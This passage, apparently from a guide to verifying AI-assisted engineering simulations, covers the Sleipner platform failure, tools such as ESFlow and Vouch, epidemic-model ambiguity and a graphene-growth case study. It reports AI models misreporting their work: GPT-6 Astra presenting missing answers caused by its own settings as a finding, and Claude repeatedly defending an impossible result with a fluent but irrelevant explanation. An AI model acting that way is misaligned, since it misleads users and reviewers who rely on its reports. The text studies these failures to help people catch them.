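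In *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000) describe the analysis of the failure they did for the firm that designed the platform's base. The base consisted of 24 large hollow cells. Small triangular shafts, called tricells, ran between the cells and were open at the top and filled with seawater. The water pushed outwards on the tricells' straight walls, creating a large shear force at each end of a wall, where it met its supports.

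The designers had calculated this force with a finite element analysis, which divides a structure into a mesh of small blocks called elements. *The Loss of the Sleipner A Platform* (Barry, 2013) summarises the investigation's finding that badly shaped elements made the calculated shear about 45 percent too low. The designers had also used an unsuitable curve to extend the computed stresses to the edge of the wall. As a result, the part of the wall that failed had no stirrups, the steel bars that resist shear.

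A calculation on paper would have exposed the error. The water presses evenly on the wall, so by symmetry each end carries half the load:

shear force at each end = pressure × span / 2

At a depth of 65 metres, where the wall failed, seawater exerts a pressure of about 650 kilonewtons per square metre. If the wall spans 4 metres, a round number chosen for illustration, each end of a strip one metre high carries 1,300 kilonewtons. An analysis that was 45 percent too low would have given about 715 kilonewtons. This hand calculation needs no mesh, so distorted elements cannot affect it. Ramsay Maunder Associates' *NBC Number 06* (2016), an engineering exercise about the accident, also treats the tricell's shear force as something an engineer can find from statics.

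An assistant could do a version of this check automatically. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, points out that finite element stresses satisfy the balance of forces only approximately, while the forces at the mesh points balance the applied load. Software can add up the mesh-point forces along the end of a wall and compare the total with the force calculated from the stresses.

Calculating the force correctly might not have been enough to save the platform, because the designers also overestimated the wall's strength. Their design code predicted that the wall would fail at a depth of 120 metres, and it needed to withstand only 105, including the safety margin. Finding that error required better knowledge of how concrete fails. Collins and Vecchio's own analysis, which drew on years of laboratory tests, predicted failure at 62 metres.

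The designers had a procedure for checking the computer's work by hand. Their software examined thousands of locations on the structure and selected the critical ones for engineers to check. But it used the wrong shear force and the wrong strength to choose them, so it left out the ends of the tricell walls. An assistant that selects which of its results a person should review can leave out its own mistakes in the same way. The reviewer should choose some of the locations independently and estimate the forces there before looking at the assistant's figures.

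## Interpreting the results

Suppose the simulation of the steel bar has passed every check, and the assistant's report ends with "The clip settles at 60 °C because stainless steel conducts heat poorly, so this design protects the clip and is safe to use." In this one sentence, the assistant reads a number off the output, explains it, generalises from one run to a whole design, and recommends an action.

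The 60 °C result is correct, but the explanation for it is wrong. Both ends of the bar have fixed temperatures, so the middle would also settle at 60 °C in carbon steel, as one more run would show. An engineer who believed the explanation might later pay for a less conductive metal to keep another clip cool, without any benefit.

| Step | Evidence it needs | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading off: the middle settles at 60 °C | The value in the output, with its place, time and units | The assistant, with ordinary code to check it |
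| Explaining: because of the metal | A run in which only the supposed cause changes, and a measurement if the claim is about the real bar | The domain expert suggests rival causes, and the assistant runs them |
| Generalising: the design protects the clip | Runs across the conditions the heaters will meet, and measurements that cover them | Someone who knows how people use the heaters |
| Recommending: use this clip | The cost of a failure, and the alternatives and their prices | The person who makes the decision |

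A user can ask the assistant to write each of the four steps as a separate statement, followed by its evidence. In this case, the last three would have none.

### Reading off a number

For the bar, this step goes wrong mainly because of a poor choice of time or place. The middle of a carbon steel bar is only at about 41 °C after five minutes of warming up.

In other fields, getting a result from the simulation output takes a lot of analysis. An Earth system model simulates the atmosphere, oceans and land on a grid. To find the average rainfall over the Amazon basin, someone has to select the right grid cells, weight each one by its area and its share of land, and convert the units. Zhou, Qian and Leung (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, propose that language models should choose from expert-validated tools for this work instead of writing the code. In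 their system, ESFlow, the language model reads a catalogue of 24 such tools and lists which ones to run, in what order and with what settings. Ordinary software then checks the list against the catalogue and runs it.

The researchers gave six language models seven tasks about rivers and water balance, with four attempts at each. The models did every task both with the vetted tools and by writing their own Python script. If an attempt crashed, the model got the error message and up to three chances to fix it.

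| Outcome, of 168 attempts | Vetted tools, first try | Vetted tools, after repair | Own script, first try | Own script, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 137 | 143 | 9 | 15 |
| Silent error | 8 | 8 | 27 | 66 |
| Obviously wrong | 0 | 3 | 21 | 37 |
| Crashed | 23 | 14 | 111 | 50 |

Repair rescued 61 scripts from crashing, but 39 of them then produced silent errors, which no error message exposes.

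The count of 9 correct scripts understates what a current agent could do. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are no longer the newest, and they wrote each script without first exploring the data. A script also counted as correct only if its results matched, to the last digit, those of a workflow the researchers had built by hand, a standard that favours the vetted tools. One GPT-5 script was counted as a silent error because it ignored the share of land in coastal cells, although this changed its averages by only 1 to 2 percent.

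Still, no run with the vetted tools had an error in units or weighting, because the model no longer made those choices. All eight remaining silent errors came from one small model, o4-mini, which entered wrong settings. In one task it repeatedly took "1985–1989" to mean only 1985 and 1989.

Someone has to maintain and retest the tools, because a tool may keep running and return wrong numbers if a new version of the Earth system model changes a variable. The catalogue covers only land and rivers, and some language models tried to use its tools to answer requests outside that scope. The user still has to know which variable and measure suit the question.

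### Explaining a number

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case in which an AI model reported a correct number but explained it wrongly. The three researchers work at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, and gave AI models tasks from the group's own work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models. It set too low a limit on how much text those models could produce, so 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

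Repeating a few of the failed runs with a higher limit would have exposed the mistake. Similarly, in a fluid simulation, a coarse mesh may smooth away the eddies behind a cylinder, and the assistant may describe the flow as naturally steady. When an assistant explains a surprising result, it should also consider whether its own set-up caused it, and propose a run that would distinguish between the two explanations.

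*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, met Epoch's standard for its own employees on real work tasks. In October, Hong and colleagues reported tests in which the two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks that needed judgement.

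These tasks involved research about AI, not physics, and the standard was demanding. Epoch had also dropped a simple chart-making task from the series because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. But when the same model had to design a graphic from many examples of Epoch's style, it included so much information that the point was unclear. So models seem to be better at drawing a chart than at judging what it should show. Before reading the assistant's summary, a domain expert can therefore write down which results would change the decision, and then look for them in the output.

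### Two models that fit the same past

A model can match all the past data and still be wrong about what an action would do. The standard SIR model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). The number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = β (S/N) I − γ I

Here β is the transmission rate, the number of people each infected person infects per day when everyone else is susceptible, and γ is the recovery rate. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and

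dI/dt ≈ (β − γ) I

Early case counts therefore reveal only the difference between the two rates. Suppose infections are growing at 0.2 per day, which doubles them about every three and a half days. Both of these models fit perfectly:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β, per day | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Recovery rate γ, per day | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average time a person is infectious | 3.3 days | 10 days |
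| Growth rate so far | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Growth rate if transmission halves | 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05 | 0.15 − 0.1 = +0.05 |
| 1,000 infections become, 30 days later | about 220 | about 4,500 |
| Cut in transmission that stops growth | 40% | 67% |

Halving transmission ends the epidemic in model A but only slows it in model B, and we can't tell which will happen from how well the models fit past data.

An assistant that reports a single fitted model hides the fact that other models may fit the data equally well and predict different outcomes. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, fitted an SIR model of an epidemic to early data and found that the forecast depended on where the search for parameter values had started. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) compares three models, in which each early case infects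 an average of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 others respectively. All three fit the early data equally well but predict different outbreak sizes in the long term.

More case counts from the same weeks would not help. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* (2020) explains that modellers can work out the transmission rate at this stage only if they know the recovery rate from another source. Doctors could measure the recovery rate by following patients to see whether they stay infectious for about three days or ten. Case counts become more informative later in the epidemic, but the decision may be needed sooner.

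The assistant can detect the ambiguity by fixing the recovery rate at several plausible values, refitting the model each time and testing the policy in every version. If growth turns to decline in only some versions, the assistant should report that the data are not enough to tell which result is right.

Someone still has to decide what to do. A 70 percent cut in transmission would stop growth in both models, though only barely in model B. A health authority could instead halve transmission and watch infections for ten days. They would fall by about 40 percent under model A and rise by about 65 percent under model B, a difference that should be easy to detect. The choice depends on the harm done by stricter measures and by ten more days of growth, neither of which the SIR model includes. It also can't show whether a given measure, such as closing schools, would halve transmission.

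### Testing the change a question asks about

A generated simulator can have a similar weakness even when all the rules are known. Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, studied programs that language models write to simulate processes such as loan applications. In the recorded history of one process, every applicant took exactly one day to fill in a form. One generated program ignored the recorded durations and always used one day. It reproduced the history perfectly, but when asked to simulate an applicant who finished in one second, the time it predicted was a day late.

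The researchers built Vouch, a software library that decides whether to release each answer according to the change the question asks about. They call this intervention-level assurance. A language model first turns the question into a structured change, such as "one technician unavailable from 8:00 to 12:00". Vouch releases the answer only if:

1. the change matches the process description, with real names and possible values;
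2. the program exactly reproduces the recorded history of the run in question;
3. the program has not already failed a test for this kind of change;
4. no new test fails, and at least one test that alters the relevant input passes.

A typical test adds an hour of work to a different case and checks that the results change but nothing before the extra hour does. The program with the fixed one-day form fails this test immediately. None of these tests requires knowing the correct answer to the user's question.

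Vouch gives a reason whenever it declines. The possible reasons are that the request doesn't match the description, the program failed a test or the history check, the program has no input for the change, or no suitable test exists.

The main test used questions about loans, a pharmacy, manufacturing and computer operations, with correct answers from separately checked simulators. The researchers measured the share of questions answered (coverage), the wrong answers released, the correct answers kept, and the cost. Coverage matters because a checker that declined everything would never release a wrong answer. For programs written by Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the results were:

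| Check | Coverage of 7,056 program-question pairs | Wrong answers released |
|---|---|---|
| Each platform's own check | 90.0% | 277 |
| Reproducing the history | 85.1% | 207 |
| Vouch | 80.1% | 5 |

In return, Vouch declined 430 of the 6,075 correct answers. It needed about one and a half extra program runs per question.

Most of the wrong answers came from questions about routing. One asked when a loan application would finish if 30 percent of applications went one way at a certain decision and 70 percent the other. Six programs ignored the new percentages and gave the recorded finishing time, which was nearly two days too early. Comparing the programs with each other would not have revealed the error, because all six gave the same answer. Vouch caught it by finding another application that should have switched routes but had not.

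Abdul-Muumin and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 5.5 judge the answers by reading the rules, the code and the question. At the same coverage, 1.1 percent of the answers it accepted were wrong, compared with 0.2 percent for Vouch. A version of this judge that could run the program did so for only 42 percent of the pairs. Judges based on Sonnet accepted no wrong answers, but they were tested on too few cases for a firm comparison.

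Nearly all of Vouch's advantage came from one of the three platforms for generating programs. The programs from an ordinary coding agent gave no wrong answers, so Vouch could only reject correct ones. When the researchers changed the rules by adding one worker to a team, 47 percent of the programs' answers were wrong. Vouch declined to answer any question, because no program reproduced the records under the new rules. A simpler method accepted an answer only if it matched one that a language model had worked out by reading the rules. It answered nearly half of the questions, all correctly.

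The tests also relied on documents that state every rule and record the random draws, which a real business could not supply. Both epidemic models would pass tests like these, since each responds correctly to lower transmission according to its own equations. Such tests show whether a program follows the stated rules, but someone has to establish separately that the rules and rates are true.

The basic idea also applies to physics. Before testing whether the clip survives an overshoot to 120 °C, the assistant can raise the plate's temperature by 2 °C and check that the middle of the bar warms by 1 °C.

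### How strong a conclusion the results allow

An answer may also depend on choices that should not matter. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines simulations in which language models play people. In one, two players are told to be strategic and maximise their own payoff, then repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Giving GPT-5.2 these instructions as a bullet list instead of prose lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points. The same change made a difference of about 1 point for DeepSeek-V3.2. A conclusion about human cooperation could have depended entirely on the formatting.

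Ye and colleagues argue that a claim should be no stronger than its robustness tests support. Using a simulation to suggest a hypothesis requires only modest testing, such as checking that the result does not depend on one prompt or one random seed. A claim about why something happens requires more testing, and a claim about what a policy would do requires the most.

They also distinguish results that change with the conditions being simulated from results that change with how the simulation was built. Their simulated social network had to start out sufficiently sorted by opinion for most interactions to be between people who agreed. That limits where the claim applies but does not discredit it, because real networks also differ in how sorted they are. But if the result changes with the format of the instructions, it reflects how someone built the simulation. For the steel bar, a result has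 limited scope if it depends on the plate's temperature, but is unreliable if it depends on the solver version.

Ye and colleagues agree with the objection that every scientific method is sensitive to arbitrary choices, but reply that other fields have developed procedures for dealing with this sensitivity. They address the objection that testing everything would take too much work by matching the amount of testing to the claim. A robust result can still be false, as the accidentally insulated bar shows.

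### Illusions of understanding

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *Why an overreliance on AI-driven modelling is bad for science*, warn that AI's growing role could do more harm than good without clear protocols to catch errors. ESFlow and Vouch are early examples of such protocols. Both removed most of the silent errors in their own tests, though each covers a narrow range of questions. Simple work may already be safe enough. Xi (2026), in *Large language models (LLMs) demonstrated the ability to generate accurate research manuscripts*, summarises work on a platform that guides language models from data to a finished paper. The platform was reliable for simpler tasks, but human intervention remained critical as the data became more complex.

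The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett think that risks would remain even if the technical errors disappeared. In an interview for Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process* (2024), they say that scientists could end up "producing more while understanding less". They describe three illusions:

- **Explanatory depth:** people mistake access to an explanation for understanding it. An engineer who reads a fluent account of the steel bar may feel able to predict how another bar would behave.
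- **Exploratory breadth:** people mistake the questions a tool handles well for all the questions worth asking. Fifty variants of a heat sink look like a thorough search, even if every one assumes the same steady airflow.
- **Objectivity:** people assume that a tool has no point of view, or that it includes all of them. A default chosen by a programmer can then pass for a neutral fact.

They also worry about scientific monocultures, in which everyone relies on similar tools and so makes the same mistakes. Zhou and colleagues later found an example. When asked for extremes of river flow, five of the six language models first averaged the daily values into monthly ones, which smooths out short floods. Asking a second model would probably not have exposed the error.

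The evidence for the illusions themselves is less direct. Messeri and Crockett cite studies of people using search engines and of students answering test questions with AI assistance, not of engineers running simulations. Scientists have long relied on software and colleagues whose work they only partly understand. An assistant can also deepen understanding by making it easy to switch off one effect at a time and see what changes. Crockett uses machine learning in her own research and says that people can be sceptical of AI in science without hating it.

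An engineer can test for the illusion of explanatory depth by predicting the result of the next simulation before the assistant runs it. For example, the engineer could predict what happens to the clip when carbon steel replaces stainless.

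## When the user is not an expert

Many people who turn to an assistant cannot predict the result of the next run because they do not know the physics. Feldkamp and colleagues argue that language models can open modelling to people with less training in it. *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations* (2026) argues that the simulator itself verifies a novice's work because it enforces physical laws. A well-documented case from the spring of 2026 tests that argument.

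### A newcomer simulates graphene growth

Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick. One way to make it is to pass methane, hydrogen and argon at low pressure through a hot tube containing copper foil. The methane breaks up on the copper and leaves carbon behind, and the hydrogen etches some of it away. A simulation has to combine the heat, the flow, the spread of each gas and the chemistry on the copper, all of which affect one another.

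In *False Summit and Silent Drift*, Chi-Chun Chiang and Shih-Ming He describe how a researcher built such a simulation in MOOSE, once with GPT (5.4, then 5.5) and once with Claude Opus 4.6. The researcher had studied electrical engineering and knew some Python and C, but had taken no courses in fluid flow or heat transfer and had never used MOOSE or modelled this process.

The researcher prompted each assistant in three ways:

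- A single prompt asked for the complete simulation.
- A series of prompts built the model in six stages, adding one piece of physics at a time.
- The same six stages came with four instructions drawn from published research. Hydrogen must take part in both growth and etching, the transport of each gas must include its density, the covered share of the copper must stay between 0 and 1, and the partial pressure of the gas must control how densely new crystals form.

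The single prompt never produced a simulation that converged, with either assistant. The input files combined incompatible parts of MOOSE or left out links between them, and the error messages gave a newcomer nothing to act on. Building in stages eventually worked with both assistants:

| | GPT, stages only | GPT, with literature | Claude, stages only | Claude, with literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
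| Prompts for stages 1 to 5 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Prompts for stage 6 | 23 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Major corrections by the researcher | 12 | 4–5 | 12 | 5–6 |

Before each stage, the researcher set a stage gate, a numerical test the model had to pass before the next piece of physics was added.

| Stage | Physics | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heat | 300 K at both ends of the tube, 1273 K in the furnace |
| 2 | Methane spreading through the gas | Methane the same everywhere while nothing reacts |
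| 3 | Flow | Speed at the centre twice the inlet speed, within 1 percent |
| 4 | Heat and flow together | The gas speeds up in step with its falling density |
| 5 | Methane carried by the expanding gas | Mass conserved within 1 percent, and no methane lost while nothing reacts |
| 6 | Growth and etching on the copper | Coverage between 0 and 1, methane flows balanced within 0.3 percent, and the stage 5 result again when the reaction is off |

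### An inlet speed four times too high

In stage 3, GPT set the speed of the gas entering the tube to 14.6 metres per second. The correct value follows from the settings of the real reactor, in which 100.5 standard cubic centimetres of gas enter per minute. "Standard" means the volume the gas would fill at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure, or 760 Torr. The tube is at 800 mTorr (0.8 Torr) and the gas enters at 300 K, so it takes up far more room:

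100.5 × (760 / 0.8) × (300 / 273) ≈ 105,000 cm³ per minute ≈ 1,750 cm³ per second

The tube is 2.54 cm across, so its cross-section is π × 1.27² ≈ 5.07 cm², and

speed = 1,750 / 5.07 ≈ 345 cm/s = 3.45 m/s

GPT probably used the furnace temperature for the inlet, since 3.45 × 1273 / 300 = 14.6. The mistake was hard to notice because the gas does move at about 14.6 metres per second on average once it is hot.

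The check at stage 3 could not catch the wrong speed because the gate compared the speed at the centre of the tube with the speed at the inlet, and that ratio stays the same if both are four times too high. The error remained through 13 more prompts, until the researcher recalculated the speed during stage 6. Chiang and He call this silent drift, in which an unchecked number or shape enters the model early and stays through later stages because nobody has a reason to look at it again.

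The gate may also have used the wrong number. Gas at the centre of a round tube moves at twice the average speed, but Chiang and He write that all their simulations used a flat, two-dimensional slice of the tube, where the factor is 1.5. They also mention early attempts with a round geometry, so perhaps the gate dates from those. A correct simulation of the flat version would have failed the gate. A newcomer can copy a textbook formula accurately without knowing which shape it applies to.

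### Methane loss that looked like chemistry

As the gas heats up from 300 K to 1273 K, it expands to about four times its volume and speeds up accordingly. Let ρ be the density of the gas, u its speed and Y the share of its mass that is methane. For a steady flow along the tube with no reaction, and leaving out diffusion for simplicity, the same mass of methane has to pass every point x each second:

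d(ρuY)/dx = 0

The same is true of the gas as a whole, so ρu is constant, and Y must be constant too. Without the instructions from the literature, both assistants chose a MOOSE term that leaves out the density:

d(uY)/dx = 0

Now uY is constant instead, so when the speed rises by a factor of 4.24, Y falls to 24 percent of its inlet value. Methane seems to disappear in the hot part of the tube, where the copper is and where a real reaction would consume the methane.

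The full simulation included strong diffusion, and the size of the false methane loss depended on how the faulty term entered the equation. In one version, methane dropped by 0.7 percent around the copper. In another, it fell to 27 percent of the inlet value across the heated zone. Either plot could be mistaken for the result of a chemical reaction. Both times, MOOSE accurately solved the wrong equation, so it did not protect the newcomer from the error.

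A user can detect this error without knowing anything about graphene by switching off the reaction and running the simulation again. Nothing can then consume methane, so any methane loss in the results is not real.

Chiang and He set the limit at a difference of 0.01 percent between the inlet and the outlet, but this version of the test can miss a change inside the tube. Both ends are at 300 K, so the gas slows down again as it cools, and in the simplified equation above Y returns to its inlet value by the outlet, even if it dips deeply in between. It is safer to look for a change anywhere in the tube, as the gate for stage 2 requires.

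The error took some work to repair because the MOOSE term has no setting for density. Claude tried a workaround, but it produced a false loss of 4.4 percent of the mass. A different set of MOOSE terms, made for gases whose density varies, reduced the false loss to below 0.01 percent.

### A surface that filled up in half a second

The last stage calculates θ, the share of the copper that graphene covers:

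dθ/dt = (J_dep − J_etch) / Γ

J_dep is the rate at which carbon settles on each square metre, J_etch is the rate at which hydrogen removes it, and Γ is the amount of carbon in a complete layer. Carbon settles only on bare copper in this model, so J_dep must contain the factor (1 − θ), which slows the growth as the surface fills.

Claude got this wrong in three versions, even with instructions from the literature. The first left out the factor (1 − θ) and the etching. The second had a reaction that did not affect the gas, a fixed methane concentration written into the code, and a unit error. The third had an inverted density formula, and the copper was 98.5 percent covered after half a second. Yet the run converged, the coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and the mass balanced almost to the limit of the computer's precision.

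When the researcher questioned the result, Claude replied that the Damköhler number was low. This number compares how fast a reaction runs with how fast the gas delivers material to it. A low value means methane arrives faster than the copper uses it, which is true of this reactor and explains why the methane stays evenly spread. But it does not explain how a layer could form in half a second. Prompted twice more, Claude gave longer versions of the same argument.

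GPT gave the same explanation for the opposite problem. In one of its models, a mistake in the density formula had almost stopped the reaction, and GPT attributed the unchanged methane to a low Damköhler number. The same explanation fit a reaction that was far too fast and one that had nearly stopped, so it was not evidence for either. The researcher found the mistake by making the copper artificially thick to exaggerate an effect that should have been there.

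A rough estimate would have exposed Claude's error without any discussion of Damköhler numbers. The time to form a layer is about the amount of carbon in it divided by the rate at which carbon settles on bare copper. With the values that Chiang and He list for the corrected GPT models,

τ ≈ Γ / J_dep = (6.3 × 10⁻⁵) / (7.13 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 880 seconds

This is about 15 minutes. Chiang and He give a time on the order of 100 seconds, and they base their statement that the surface filled 200 times too fast on that figure. Their other figures don't resolve the difference, because the deposition rate in the corrected Claude model implies about 90 seconds, while the relaxation rate they quote for the same model implies about 1,740 seconds.

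The proposed gate rejects any result more than ten times faster than the estimate. The faulty model's result of half a second is 180 times faster than even the shortest estimate, so it fails in every case. But the estimates differ by a factor of nearly twenty, so a tenfold error could easily have gone unnoticed. A user who doesn't know which numbers to put in can catch only gross mistakes with estimates of this kind.

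### The knowledge threshold

The false methane loss and the instant graphene layer are what Chiang and He call false summits, silent errors in the equations themselves. They explain both with the idea of a knowledge threshold. Someone who knows how fast graphene grows sees immediately that half a second is absurd, while someone below the threshold sees a smooth curve and a convincing explanation. To recognise the error, a newcomer needs the knowledge that the assistant was supposed to make unnecessary.

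Stage gates are a way out of the circle because they replace a judgement about plausibility with a number that the user works out beforehand. Here they only partly succeeded, since the gates written in advance covered the methane loss but let through the wrong inlet speed and the instant graphene layer. Chiang and He recommend gates that would have caught both errors, an independent calculation of the speed and the estimate of the growth time, but they arrived at these only after making the mistakes. An engineer who works with such reactors would probably have asked for both checks at the start.

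The instructions from the literature helped greatly with the equations. The number of prompts in stage 6 fell from 23 to 2 for GPT and from 11 to 4 for Claude, and debugging fell from about half of GPT's effort in that stage to about 15 percent. The assistants followed a fact more reliably when it was worded as a requirement, such as "species transport must use" a given form, than when it was presented as background.

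The instructions did not prevent mistakes in units, missing terms or wrong explanations. When Claude was told to include density in the methane transport equation, it put density in the flow term but left it out of the diffusion term. Chiang and He write that the instructions prevented all errors of geometry, missing physics and equation form in the stages the instructions covered, but their list of failures includes errors of all three kinds from the runs with literature.

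Part of the saving may also come from hindsight. One person did all the runs, and one of the four instructions specifies the density term that both assistants had left out. A newcomer would have to pick those four facts out of a large literature without knowing which mistakes they prevent.

This is one person's experience with one problem, and that person also decided what counted as a failure and classified the failures. The descriptions are not always consistent. In the main text, the upside-down density formula speeds up the growth, but in the appendix it nearly stops the reaction. He, the coauthor, had already published experiments and flow simulations of graphene growth, so the newcomer had more expertise close by than most would. The finished model also uses estimated reaction rates, one of which the researcher had to raise 53-fold before any carbon settled, so Chiang and He present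 the model as physically consistent and not as a prediction of how fast graphene grows. The case is good evidence that such failures happen and can be hard to see, but it can't show how common they are.

### How novices and experts use the same assistant

Larger studies show what novices do differently, though they cover less of the physics. In *Learning Programming of Agent-based Modeling with LLM Companions*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2024) watched 17 experts and 13 novices write simulations in NetLogo, a language for modelling many individuals that follow simple rules. Each person brought a task, such as modelling how honeybees regulate the temperature of a hive, and worked on it with ChatGPT and then with NetLogo Chat, an assistant the researchers had built to ask more questions and show its sources.

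Eleven of the 13 novices began by asking for the whole model, while 9 of the 17 experts began with a small part of it. One novice asked GPT-4 for a complete model of people promoting political views and then spent 20 minutes asking it to fix the errors, without success. One expert started with code that drew a rectangle and built on that.

Novices also concentrated on the explanation and copied the code, while experts concentrated on the code and often skipped the explanation. The novices' habit would have been worse for the graphene model, because the explanations were fluent and the mistakes were in the code. One novice told the researchers that she couldn't check what she was reading because she understood only about 20 percent of it. Chen and colleagues trace the difference to gaps in four kinds of knowledge: the concepts of modelling, the basics of the language, experience of debugging,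 and how to prompt an assistant.

The study is now mainly of historical interest because most participants used GPT-3.5, which often wrote NetLogo code that would not run. A 2026 agent would fix such errors itself, and the novice with the political model would probably have a simulation that runs within a few minutes. But he could at least tell from the errors that frustrated him that he did not have a model yet. The mistakes that remain are those that produce no error message, as Xiao and colleagues found with fluid flow.

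A later study looked at novices who knew some of the physics. For *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling*, Fredly, Odden and Zwickl (2026) interviewed 19 students in Oslo in autumn 2024. The students had chosen their own problems in electromagnetism and simulated them, and most had used GPT-4o.

Twelve of the 19 students took shortcuts when debugging, often by pasting in the code and asking for a fix. This worked well for ordinary programming errors but badly for errors in the physics. One student simulating a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, kept asking ChatGPT why his code didn't work. He had left out one of the fields, which he could have looked up on Wikipedia. Another made his model of a loudspeaker so complicated that he could no longer explain the code. He had ChatGPT write automatic tests as well, but his results were still wrong.

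The nine students who felt they benefited most from AI for coding all used it for small pieces they already understood, such as making a particular plot or adding a dimension to a working simulation. The students had volunteered, and nobody measured their skill separately, so the more capable ones may have worked this way from the start.

An assistant could also make up for some of a user's missing knowledge by objecting to bad ideas. *Who's the Leader?* (2025), a study of novices debugging machine-learning code, found that ChatGPT did not firmly correct their misconceptions. Current models may be better at this. Expertise also does not always determine who benefits from AI. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) cites programming studies in which prior experience helped people use AI, others in which it made no difference, and one in which AI hindered the experts.

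### What users learn along the way

A novice who learned the physics by working with an assistant would eventually be able to check the assistant's work. The evidence on whether people learn this way is mixed, and the outcome seems to depend largely on what they ask the assistant to do.

The most encouraging result comes from a physics course described in *Leveraging generative artificial intelligence for simulation-based physics experiments* (Ben-Zion, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). One group of students used Claude to build a simulator of the electric potential around charges, tested it against the formula V = kq/r, where q is the charge and r the distance from it, and asked Claude for corrections and additions. A second group used a finished simulator, and a third did the experiment with real equipment.

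On five questions asked immediately afterwards, the students who had built a simulator did as well as those who had been given one, and both groups did better than the group that used equipment. By the midterm and final exams, after more teaching for everyone, the groups no longer differed. So building the simulator with AI did not harm the students' learning. But the instructors' opening prompt specified the right formula, and the students knew what to test, whereas the graphene researcher had to work out both.

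Experiments in programming are less encouraging. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who worked with AI with 26 who worked without it. On one task, the AI group took about half as long. Immediately after the session, 48 percent of the AI group could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85 percent of the other group. Two days later, 41 percent of the AI group could not recall a single line, compared with 4 percent of the other group. Remembering a line is a narrow test of understanding, but someone who can't remember what is in a simulation's set-up is unlikely to notice when a later version changes it.

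Two studies summarised in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) suggest why the results differ. In one, software engineers who learned a new library with AI scored 17 percent lower on a quiz than those who learned without it, and the losses were mainly among people who delegated the work. In the other, access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gains were mainly among people who had asked it to explain concepts. People in both studies chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

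Users can also misjudge how much they have learned. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people did better on logic puzzles with AI than they later did without it. Nobody appears to have followed users of simulation assistants for long enough to see whether they cross the knowledge threshold or stop making progress towards it.

Asking for explanations seems to help people learn, but explanations misled the graphene researcher. The difference is in what the user asks the assistant to explain. A user who asks what a Damköhler number is can check the answer against a textbook, but asking why a strange result is correct tells the assistant to defend that result.

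### What a non-expert can check alone

Someone who could not derive the equations can still do a good deal of checking, provided the checks produce a number or a clear yes or no:

1. **Recalculate every input that comes from the apparatus.** The inlet speed needed only multiplication, division and the area of a circle. The formula should come from a textbook or a data sheet, not from the assistant that wrote the file.
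2. **Switch off the cause and see whether the effect disappears.** Without a reaction, methane must stay the same everywhere. This test finds only effects that appear from nowhere. If the plate, the block and the steel bar all start at 20 °C, the bar stays at 20 °C whether or not its right end is accidentally insulated.
3. **Exaggerate one input.** Warming the cooling block by 20 °C should warm the middle of the bar by 10 °C, but in the insulated version it has no effect.
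4. **Estimate how large or how slow the result should be before running the simulation.** A tenfold disagreement needs a cause, and the user should find it before reading any explanation of the result.
5. **Build in stages.** If the user saves each version that passes its gate, there is a working model to go back to when a later one fails.
6. **Measure something.** Non-experts often own the apparatus. Taping a thermometer to a bar takes no knowledge of heat transfer, and the reading does not depend on anything the assistant wrote.

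None of these is enough on its own. Giabbanelli notes that non-experts tend to judge an assistant's work by one measure, while experts use several. The graphene layer that formed instantly passed three numerical checks before failing a check of how long it took to form.

The best time to bring in an expert is before the assistant builds anything. The expert can say which effects the model must include and put the right numbers in the gates, which might take an hour or two. For the graphene model, an expert could have supplied the density term, the factor (1 − θ), the growth time and the correct ratio for the flow in a flat channel. Of the six checks, only the measurement could reveal an effect that nobody thought to include.

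A non-expert should ask for help when a check fails and the assistant explains the failure without doing a run to test the explanation. They should also ask when two reasonable estimates differ by more than the decision can tolerate, as 90 and 1,740 seconds would for someone planning a production schedule. If no measurement is possible and a wrong answer would be expensive or dangerous, the user needs an expert even if every check has passed. Sending the expert the specification, the pass/fail criteria and the failed runs along with the final plots will save them time, since the failed runs often show where the model is weakest.

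## Why reviewers approve wrong results and what reduces it

An expert reviewing a simulation may approve a wrong result despite knowing enough physics to spot the mistake. One common cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly. Psychologists first described it in aviation, long before language models existed.

### Automation bias and complacency

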